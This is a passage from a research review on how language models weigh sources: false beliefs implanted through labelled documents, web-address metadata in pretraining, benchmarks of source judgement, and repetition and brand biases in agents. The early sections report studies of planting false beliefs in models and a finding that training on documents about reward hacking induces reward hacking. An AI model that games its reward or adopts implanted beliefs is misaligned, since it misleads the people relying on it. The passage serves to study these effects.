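Suppose a labelled document gives 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes. If the model raises its probability for "450" from 1 to 90 percent, the loss on that token falls from about 4.6 to 0.1. The loss falls by the same amount whether the model now predicts 450 in every recipe or only after the label. Training would penalise the broader change only if unlabelled documents gave the right temperature.

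This account predicts that stronger wording won't help, but that unlabelled examples with ordinary answers will. Both predictions fit the evidence, since the Makebelievistan label failed and Sutradhar and Roger's ordinary questions reduced leakage. But by the same reasoning, adding blatant errors or an instruction to pretend shouldn't help either, and those additions did weaken or prevent belief, so the loss explains why a false claim can spread beyond its label but not why it sometimes doesn't.

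Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend worked because the model already had a separate way of producing role-play, and training changed its role-play instead of its ordinary answers. Something similar may happen with blatant errors, which the model already treats as false.

A model can also learn more from training than which words to repeat. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary work using documents that discussed models exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, but gave no examples. Training on these documents could make the behaviour more or less common. So a label's meaning could affect what a model learns, even though the warnings mostly failed.

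Another explanation is that the label is missing when someone asks the question. The sleeper effect in people works this way, and reminding them of the source can restore their doubts. If models were similar, repeating the label with the question should weaken the belief. Telling the fine-tuned models that they had just learned something false lowered belief only slightly, but their training documents had no labels to remind them of. A fairer test would be to train a model on labelled documents and then repeat the label with the question.

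The missing label can't fully explain why the belief persists, because the instruction to pretend was also missing, and in that case the belief disappeared. Another clue comes from the standard training recipe, which starts every document with a short tag that users never type. This tag made the models less likely to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, but hardly weakened their belief in the claim. The models had learned to associate the tag with talking about the subject without making their belief depend on it.

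The result may also be specific to fine-tuning on a narrow topic. Pretraining data includes novels and fan fiction that describe Hogwarts as a real school, but also reviews and encyclopedia entries that say J. K. Rowling invented it. The original Qwen3-8B treated famous fictional things as almost certainly unreal, so pretraining can teach a model that something is fictional even if it appears in many documents. The model probably learns this from documents like the reviews and encyclopedia entries rather than from labels on the novels. Slocum and colleagues' longer warnings also said that the claim was false, but each one came just before a document that assumed it was true.

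Adding 40,000 web pages to the training data made the models mention the implanted subject less often, but left their belief about as strong. This does not rule out narrow training as the cause, because half the training documents were still about a single claim, a far larger share than any satirical story would have in pretraining. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether their fictional documents would have any visible effect if they made up 0.0005 percent of a pretraining corpus.

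Narrow training can also weaken a model's internal distinction between true and false statements, even when the training text is accurate. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports probe scores from 0 to 1 for simple statements. In Llama 3 8B, true statements originally scored 0.88 higher than false ones on average. After training on documents about a false claim, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim. Training on conversations about booking trips left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the text being an unfamiliar kind rather than from it being false.

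## Does it help to train a model with each document's web address?

Placing each document's web address before its text often makes training more efficient and lets users steer what the model writes. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether it makes the model give more weight to reliable sites. It might, because an address shows which pages come from the same place, though not whether they are true, and models given random tags as sources did learn to discount the unreliable ones.

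### Early experiments

Metadata is information about a document, such as its address, date or author. Developers usually train models on the text alone. In metadata conditioning, they include some metadata with the text, so the model learns to predict a document's text given its source.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a model that Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training documents began with "control codes", such as the website they came from, and a user could put a code in the prompt to get text of that kind.

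In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues used source-aware training, which attaches an identifier to each document, usually after the text, so that the model can later cite the documents behind its answers. This comes close to storing a claim with its source, but a model that can cite a source may still give it too much weight.

Also in 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and unrelated text, then tested how well the models remembered the biographies. Models stored more of the facts when each biography began with a special token. They argued that the token helped the model recognise a high-quality source, and that web addresses might do the same. But the experiment used only two kinds of document, and the unmarked kind was irrelevant to the test rather than false. The model learned which documents were worth remembering, but this is a different skill from judging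 which of two conflicting documents is right.

### Training with addresses, then without

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90 percent of training, they put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document. They use only the domain, the part of the address that identifies the site.

The model reads the address and can use it to predict the document's text, but the loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the address. When Gao and colleagues included the address tokens in the loss, performance fell slightly.

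The last 10 percent of training is the cooldown, which uses documents without addresses. It is necessary because users rarely begin a question with a web address. When tested without addresses on ten standard benchmarks, a model that had seen only documents with addresses averaged 50.3 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained without addresses. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7 percent. Spreading the same share of documents without addresses throughout training worked almost as well, at 56.4 percent.

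These results are for models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent, so MeCo matched it with 33 percent less data. Models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also improved. However, the gain is only about one percentage point, and Gao and colleagues trained each model once.

One of the ten benchmarks was TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. Ordinary training on more data raised it to 37.8 percent, and so did training on better-selected data, so most of the improvement can be explained without assuming that the model learned to distrust sites that repeat misconceptions.

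Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string. The average stayed at 56.7 percent, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together and didn't need meaningful names like "wikipedia". Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked nearly as well, at 56.6 percent.

They offer two possible explanations. The model may learn to give priority to documents from useful sources, or it may organise what it learns more effectively without learning which groups of documents are good. The first would be a step towards trusting sources. The result with random strings is consistent with both, since a model can learn a site's record whatever the site is called. The result with topic labels slightly favours the second, because a topic often reveals nothing about who published the page.

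### Which labels speed up training

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on documents accompanied by full web addresses, scores for educational quality, or labels for topic and format. Only the full addresses sped up training. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion.

The advantage depended on whether the prompt contained worked examples. With five examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 percent on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 percent for the ordinary model. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7 percent. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo itself but couldn't reproduce its benefit, possibly because they used different training data and a different evaluation system.

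A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality and topic labels had failed because they were too coarse. The original quality score had only three grades in this dataset, and there were 576 combinations of topic and format. The new labels were a two-digit quality score and free-form topic descriptions. The researchers also tried placing the labels after the text and training the model to predict them. The table shows average benchmark scores.

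| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality, three grades | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

An ordinary model scored 46.7 percent. Combining the address with the detailed quality score helped early in training, but the advantage had disappeared by the end.

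Addresses probably reduce the training loss partly because the model can copy words from them. For example, an address ending in "/wiki/Metadata" contains a word that is about to appear on the page. Copying doesn't explain all of the benchmark gains, because the domain alone raised the average to 47.2 percent, more than the rest of the address did.

Adding the same five meaningless new tokens to every document raised the average to 47.1 percent. The model seems to have used them to record something about a document's quality, since its attention to them differed between good and bad documents. But the tokens gave it no information about where any document came from, so this result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that these gains reflect trust.

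The quality score comes closest of these labels to measuring reliability. But it estimates how educational a page is, so a clear lesson with a factual error could still score well.

Developers have used metadata to train much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a 196-billion-parameter model, describes placing each text's type, language, domain and source before it. The loss included the metadata for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then only the text. The stated reasons are better use of data and faster training.

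### What a chosen address changes

A user can put an address in the prompt of a model trained this way. In one test, Gao and colleagues gave their model questions about everyday knowledge without any worked examples. It answered 54.7 percent correctly with no address, 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the model's writing less toxic. The address doesn't have to be real, and some of their prompts used invented ones such as "factquizmaster.com".

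The model may simply predict different text for a trivia site than for 4chan. Trivia sites contain many correct short answers, so a good imitation of one will often be correct too. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model trusts the trivia site more.

Fan and colleagues' examples in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* show what happens when imitation and accuracy come apart. They strengthened the effect of the metadata with this rule:

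score = score without metadata + γ × (score with metadata − score without metadata)

The model calculates a score for each possible next token, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly the metadata affects that score. The metadata has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and an exaggerated effect when γ is above 1. With labels for a fashion blog and γ set to 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". A respectable address didn't prevent errors either. Given the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and X-rays, which were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg, respectively.

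### Why a model told the source may recognise it less well

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a downside to metadata in experiments with artificial languages. Each document was a string of symbols generated by one of 32 grammars. A grammar had five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each level. The metadata identified the rules used at one, three or all five levels. Half the training documents included this metadata, and the other half had blanks in its place.

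The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a string, without labels, and asked them to complete it. The table shows how often the result was grammatical.

| Levels labelled in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

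When prompts contained only five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Probes of their internal activity identified the grammar no better than chance. With longer prompts, these failures largely disappeared, and some labels helped slightly. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that metadata improves performance on long prompts, but the model trained with all five labels never clearly beat the one trained with none.

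As with genre, a model predicts better if it can work out which source a document comes from. Suppose half the stories about a town's new head of medicine come from a newspaper and half from a satirical site. At a certain point in the story, the next word is never "plumber" in the newspaper, but it is 30 percent of the time on the satirical site. A model that can't tell the two sources apart gives "plumber" a probability of 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. If the style of a satirical story leads the model to assign a 90 percent probability to satire, the figure rises to 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent. When the next word is in fact "plumber", the model's loss on it falls from 1.90 to 1.31, so training strengthens whatever in the model recognised the style.

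Now suppose the satirical site's address comes first. The model can immediately give "plumber" a probability of 30 percent, for a loss of 1.20. Noticing the absurd headline wouldn't lower the loss any further, so this document doesn't teach the model to recognise satire by its style.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use the same reasoning to argue for metadata. If a model has to infer whether a text comes from Wikipedia or Reddit, whoever writes the prompt can influence the inference, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit may change how the model continues. Supplying the source removes the need to infer it. This would help against a crank who imitates a medical journal, provided that the model receives the true address. It doesn't help when a user pastes a satirical story into a chat without the site's name, and there the model may do worse because it learned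 to rely on addresses.

Including documents without metadata in training should still push a model to learn to recognise sources from the text. In the artificial languages, where half the documents had no labels, this wasn't enough. Puzzlingly, the models there still predicted the next symbol as well on average as models trained without labels, even near the start of a string, where poor recognition of the grammar should have hurt prediction most.

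Results on real text are more encouraging. In *Beyond URLs*, probes identified an article's author and a document's quality more accurately from models trained with addresses than from an ordinary model. The probes used up to 100 tokens of each document, so this result doesn't rule out trouble on very short prompts. Putting the address after the text might avoid that problem, because the model then has to infer the source from what it has read. This barely improved benchmark scores, but the benchmarks don't test whether a model can recognise a source.

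### From steering to trust

*The SMeL Test* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of media literacy for language models, suggests that training with metadata could help models judge sources. It argues that models trained without metadata have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. But better training efficiency or more control over style wouldn't show that a model had learned to believe the better source.

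In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come closer by testing whether metadata helps a model choose between conflicting answers. They trained models on news articles, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes census figures, naming first one country in the prompt and then another. They counted a success when the model's preference between two answers moved in the right direction for both countries.

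With 3 billion parameters, the model trained with metadata succeeded on 24.1 percent of the pairs and the model trained without it on 21.4 percent. With 1 billion, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 percent. Training with metadata helped, but much of both models' ability came from naming the country in the prompt. The task also differs from judging reliability, since each answer is correct in its own country. A model that treated a newspaper and a crank website this way would give the answer of whichever site's address was in the prompt.

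*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) shows that a network can learn how much to rely on one kind of information. Small networks learned to predict numbers from a description of the underlying rule. The description was correct 100, 99 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the network. Each network gave the description about as much weight as its reliability in training justified. When the reliability changed in testing, the networks kept using the old weight, because nothing in the description revealed the change. Each network learned only one level of reliability, so the experiment doesn't show whether one model can learn a separate level for each of many websites.

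A direct test could combine this idea with *MAPLE*'s comparison of matched models. Researchers would invent two news sites and add the same number of articles from each to a pretraining corpus, all in the same style. Each question would have two possible answers, and other documents in the corpus would show that the first site is right 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. On other questions, the two sites would contradict each other and no other document would mention the subject. One model would train with the addresses and another on the same text without them. The disputed claims would have to stay out of the cooldown, because the model would see them there without their sources.

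The researchers would then ask about the disputed claims without giving an address. The model trained without addresses cannot tell the sites apart, so it should favour each about equally. If the sites make their errors independently, the probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The odds are 6 to 1, so a model that had learned both records perfectly would give the first site's answer a probability of about 86 percent. A model that had learned only to imitate each site would stay near 50 percent.

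Repeating the questions with each site's address in the prompt would test whether the model has learned which site made which claim. The model could reproduce the second site's claim when continuing one of that site's articles and still give the first site's answer to a question asked without an address.

Another version of the experiment would add ten sites that reprint everything the less reliable site publishes, to see whether the copies lead the model to favour that site.

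## Can models rank sources, and do they follow the better one?

Language models can usually distinguish a reputable source from a disreputable one, and when the two contradict each other, the better models mostly follow the reputable one. They do much worse when only a disreputable source answers the question, because most of them repeat its claim. In smaller open models, printing a weak source's claim twice is enough to outweigh a stronger source.

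### Rating news outlets

Researchers test a model's stated judgements by comparing them with professional ratings of news outlets. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* describes two of the services that produce such ratings. NewsGuard, a company, scores websites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of credibility and transparency, and researchers generally treat websites that score below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates outlets for factual accuracy and political bias. Agreement with either service shows only that a model shares a professional standard. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) notes that Media Bias/Fact Check's standard is contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

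Yang and Menczer ran an early test in *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* (2023), asking ChatGPT to rate a varied set of outlets, including satirical sites and some that don't publish in English. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They extended the work to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2024). The larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. Declining is the better response to an obscure outlet, but a simple accuracy score may not reward it.

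Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared six models' reliability ratings of 2,286 English-language news sites with those of the professional services. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model read the text of a site's homepage and had to call the outlet reliable or unreliable, without being given a definition of either word.

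NewsGuard considered 1,098 of the sites unreliable, and the models agreed on 85 to 97 percent of them. They did worse on the 1,188 reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. On 916 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models were often more than 90 percent accurate about the best and worst outlets, but they disagreed with each other about those in the middle. GPT-4o mini called 75 percent of the middle group unreliable, while Gemini split it more evenly.

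Nearly half the sites in this sample were unreliable, which can make rejecting a third of the good outlets look less serious than it would be in practice. If a search returned nine reliable outlets for every unreliable one, a model that caught 95 percent of the bad outlets and rejected 33 percent of the good ones would throw out about three good outlets for every bad one.

Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models mistakenly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme political language and misinformation often appear together in training data, so the models confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. They don't think the pattern shows partisan loyalty.

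### What the ratings depend on

Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords explaining each rating. For reliable outlets, the models gave keywords about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 often cited "local news". For unreliable outlets, they gave "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias", and picked out terms such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from the homepages. A politician's name is a poor sign of inaccuracy, since the keywords summarising each site's content were similar for reliable and unreliable outlets. But a model's explanation doesn't necessarily reveal what produced its rating, so the keywords are only indirect evidence.

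The homepage made little difference. Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the web address and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 with the homepage to 0.78 with the address alone, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models were therefore relying heavily on what they had learned about each outlet in training.

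A model can use a publisher's remembered reputation to judge a source, much as the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study used reputations they looked up. Loru and colleagues seem too harsh in treating this as a weakness on the grounds that a model recalling a reputation hasn't evaluated anything. However, the model won't remember a reputation for a new site, and what it remembers may be out of date if an outlet has changed owners.

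In a smaller experiment, 50 people in Rome and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure for judging Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both could assess, Gemini flagged every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also many of the reliable ones. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

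Gemini and the people both put factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently ranked openness about ownership among its top three criteria, while the people rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Checking ownership would have exposed minimumwage.com, the public relations site that misled most of the historians. But finding out who owns a website is harder than ranking ownership highly, and Gemini could read only the outlet's own pages.

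### A better source and a worse one

Models have to answer questions from search results more often than they are asked to rate a newspaper. *The SMeL Test* measures whether they use their knowledge of sources when answering from such documents. It uses seven kinds of source, listed here from roughly most to least trustworthy: *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, the discussion forum Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial documents of unknown origin.

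GPT-4o wrote documents in each style about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could already know the answers. Every document came with a web address or other source label, and the researchers mixed in irrelevant web pages. The prompt warned the model to discard untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

- Only one document, from a bad source, answers the question, and the model should say that it doesn't know.
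- A good source and a bad one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the good source's figure.
- The model writes a factual summary from a good source and a bad one, and should leave out what only the bad one claims.

The table shows how often four models failed when the bad source was 4chan, fan fiction or an unknown author. Each range spans the failure rates across sources or pairs of sources.

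| Model | Lone bad source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% | 20–46% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–42% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% | 5–25% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* over 4chan when they disagreed, but it repeated 4chan's figure 99 percent of the time when 4chan was the only source. (Its 28 percent in the second column is an outlier, from Wikipedia against an unknown author. It failed at most 8 percent of the time on the other eight pairs.) A model can resolve a contradiction just by ranking the two sources, but to reject a lone source it also needs a threshold for how good a source must be before it gives an answer.

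The prompt told the models to ignore sources such as 4chan and admit that they didn't know, and the test counted only an admission as a success. The models' answers are still partly defensible, because if a 4chan post is the only evidence about an agency's budget, its figure may be a better guess than any other number. A historian in that position would attribute the figure by writing "a post on 4chan states".

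That defence doesn't apply to fan fiction, whose author never offered the figure as fact. Yet Gemini repeated fan fiction 71 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for unknown authors and 37 percent for 4chan. Across the three tasks, models were generally a little more likely to use fan fiction than 4chan or unknown authors. They may be better at recognising a source with a bad reputation than a genre that makes no factual claims.

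All the models trusted Reddit more than the other weak sources, and in the summaries even Gemini included Reddit's claims 57 to 67 percent of the time. Including them is less clearly a mistake, since *The SMeL Test* classes Reddit as potentially trustworthy and the claims didn't contradict the better source.

Larger models did little better than smaller ones in the same family. Google's Gemma 3 models with 27 billion and 4 billion parameters differed meaningfully only on contradictions involving unknown authors, and Llama 3 70B was arguably worse than Llama 3 8B at resolving contradictions.

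The researchers tested the second task on real news articles. They paired Reuters articles with articles on the same events from sites that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. Into each pair they inserted a harmless invented detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, which differed between the two articles. Llama 3.3 70B failed on 43 percent of these pairs, GPT-4o on 29 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24 percent. All three had done better on the invented documents, where a forum post looks very different from a newspaper article.

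Gemini failed on the real articles mostly by abstaining. It answered "I don't know" 22 percent of the time, so it can have given the unreliable site's answer in only about 2 percent of cases. In one case, it explained that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still didn't choose. Gemini may therefore have done best with a lone bad source partly because it abstains more readily in general, which led to failures when a good source was available.

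### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

When asked directly, every model in *The SMeL Test* could identify which sources were better. One of Gemini's summaries shows that a model can have this knowledge and still not use it. While planning the summary, Gemini noted that a document was fan fiction, "not a factual source", and that its claims needed support from elsewhere, which no other document provided. Gemini nevertheless wrote in a later draft that the agency might run grant programmes, and in the final version it named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

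Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This lets them refer back to their assessment of a source, but they also copy the bad claim into those steps, where it looks like any other part of the draft. In one long piece of reasoning, a warning appeared early on, and Gemini had stopped following it by the end. *The SMeL Test* concludes that reasoning models did much better on all three tasks, but in its results o3 included claims from 4chan, fan fiction and unknown authors in its summaries more often than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way.

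A claim can influence a model just by being in the prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a prediction from a source of stated reliability. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted answer even when the source was described as right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, or as never right, which means the predicted answer must be wrong.

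Models can also fail because they judge sources poorly. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to apply that judgement. When models had to rate each source before reconsidering an answer, the size of the change correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the source's actual reliability. The models partly followed their ratings, but those ratings were often wrong. In *The SMeL Test*, by contrast, the sources were easy to rate, so models failed mostly by not applying what they knew.

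### Invented sources

A model's treatment of Reuters or 4chan depends on what it has read about them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented the sources too, to study kinds of source without those reputations. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024 or early 2025.

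Each prompt contained two tables describing the same fictional person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. There were 7,440 such pairs. The researchers attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper such as the "Melvidra News Press", a named person, or a social media user such as "@GrantedMortal7505". The model had to choose answer A or B.

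A model may favour one answer for reasons unrelated to its source, so Schuster and colleagues measured how much the sources changed its choice:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55 percent when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 80 percent when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all pairs and presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

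Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 put both institutions above both kinds of individual, and no model's preferences were circular. Every model favoured a table with any source over one marked "No source available". The models favoured newspapers with more readers and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

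This ranking is a sensible default for birth dates, since governments keep registers of them. It would work less well for a government's account of its own misconduct, where a private witness may have less reason to lie. Schuster and colleagues say no single ranking is right in every context.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one shown in the model's choices but significantly stronger. In another 38, a significant preference reversed between the model's statements and its choices. A developer who only asked a model about its sources would usually overestimate how much they affect its choices, and would sometimes be wrong about which source it favors.

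The models had too little information to determine which table was right. But when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12 percent or less. The other four gave it between 40 and 56 percent.

A more recent model also tends to give one version without mentioning the other. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, inserted contradictory statements into collections of news articles, for instance about who was the first singer of an invented band. They tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. With about 1,000 words of news, GPT-5.2 answered each of the 2,400 queries with one name and never mentioned the alternative. The prompt asked for only a full name, which discourages comment. Without that instruction, models mentioned the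 conflict more often but still missed most contradictions. The reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting, so these results describe quick lookups rather than careful research.

### Two witnesses, or one witness twice

Schuster and colleagues next compared their strongest kind of source with their weakest. A single government agency gave one answer, and social media users gave the other in three different layouts. The gap in the table is the average change, in percentage points, from the source preference measured with one table on each side.

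| How the social media claim appeared | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users as its source | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

With two tables from two users, all 13 models switched to the users' answer. Switching can be rational, because two independent witnesses are better evidence than one. Suppose the agency is right 90 percent of the time, each user is right 70 percent of the time, and only two answers are possible. The agency's report favours its answer by 9 to 1. Each user's report favours the other answer by 7 to 3, and together they favour it by 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, so a reader should still believe the agency. If each user were right 80 percent of the time, the pair would favour their answer by 16 to 1 and the reader should switch. The users' agreement would count for more if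 there were many possible wrong answers, since two people would rarely make the same mistake by chance.

The other two layouts show that the effect came from repeating the table much more than from adding a second user. When a single table carried both users' names, the gap fell from 33.9 to 6.2 and the models went back to favouring the agency, although the same two users were reporting. When the same user's table appeared twice, the gap was 30.0, although the second copy added no evidence. Adding a second user to a repeated table therefore increased the gap by about 4 points, while printing the table a second time increased it by nearly 28. A good reader would respond about equally to two users whether they shared a table or had one each, and would ignore a repeated table from the same user.

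Two names on a single table might suggest a joint statement, which would be weaker evidence than two separate reports. That could explain some of the difference between the first two layouts, but not the effect of repeating one user. Repetition also had an effect outside social media, where models mostly favored a repeated table with no source over a single table with one.

Schuster and colleagues compare this bias to the illusory truth effect in people. Prompting the models to assess each source's credibility and not be influenced by repetition weakened the bias but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources. Fine-tuning worked better. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may overstate how easily repetition would sway a current reasoning model.

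### Preferences for familiar names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models from 2024 and 2025 judge real news outlets. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, and the others were fairly small open models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In one experiment, a model saw two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. The larger models had stronger preferences and largely favoured the same outlets as each other.

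Khan and colleagues call these latent source preferences because they appear in a model's choices even when the content gives no reason for them. They aren't necessarily a fault, since an outlet's name is evidence about its journalistic standards, and a reader choosing between two otherwise identical stories has little else to go on.

Some preferences also suited the subject. When models recommended readings for a seminar, they chose papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19 percent if they were about computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. Models treated a source described as "established in" a certain year differently from one described by the equivalent age in years. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to its rivals 80 percent of the time when the prompt gave its name, but only 53 percent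 when the prompt gave its social media handle.

Khan and colleagues tested how much these preferences matter with real articles, using 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. The models chose one of three articles about each event. Showing the outlets' names changed which articles they chose, and so did swapping the names between articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried one of those outlets' names. A dishonest publisher could exploit this by imitating a respected brand.

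Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. Instructions worked better when they specified what to look for. Asked to choose between sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent when told to prioritise price.

The preferences probably come from training, but not simply from how often a name appears. Khan and colleagues searched ten training corpora for documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. Such counts don't separate praise from criticism.

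### Agents released in 2026

Newer models have these preferences too. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues tested 12 models as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and scientific papers. Several of the models came out in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, though these are not their developers' largest. The models had to recommend something rather than establish a fact, but the task still shows whether a source's name can outweigh what a model can read for itself.

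Song and colleagues compared search results from different websites that met the same requirements, and placed each result in every position on the page. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others. Ten favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones.

They then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one. When the worse result came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it avoided, the agent chose the worse result a median of 68 percent of the time across models and subjects. When the websites were swapped, it did so 2 percent of the time. When both results came from websites the model neither clearly favoured nor avoided, the figure was 19 percent.

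A well-known website might have advantages that a short search result doesn't mention, such as easier refunds, so choosing it isn't always a mistake. To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues swapped the websites' names and addresses between results without changing the text. GPT-5.6 Luna selected the same product 27 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured website's name. The difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for scientific papers.

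Training can create such a preference even if it rewards only good choices. Song and colleagues invented pairs of online shops and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. When one shop had the better product in 80 percent of the examples, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time between equally good products. When the two shops had the better product equally often, no preference developed. The models had learned the shops' records from examples, much as GPT-3 did with TechNews and BusinessNews. A source's record is useful for breaking a tie, but the 68 percent figure suggests that models also rely on a source's reputation even when the other result is visibly better.

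A shop's name influences the agents more when other information is missing. When no price was given, the agents sometimes justified a choice by assuming that a favoured shop was cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models that Song and colleagues tested. The reduction was 28 points in one older model but only 3 or 4 in the two from 2026, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.5 27B.

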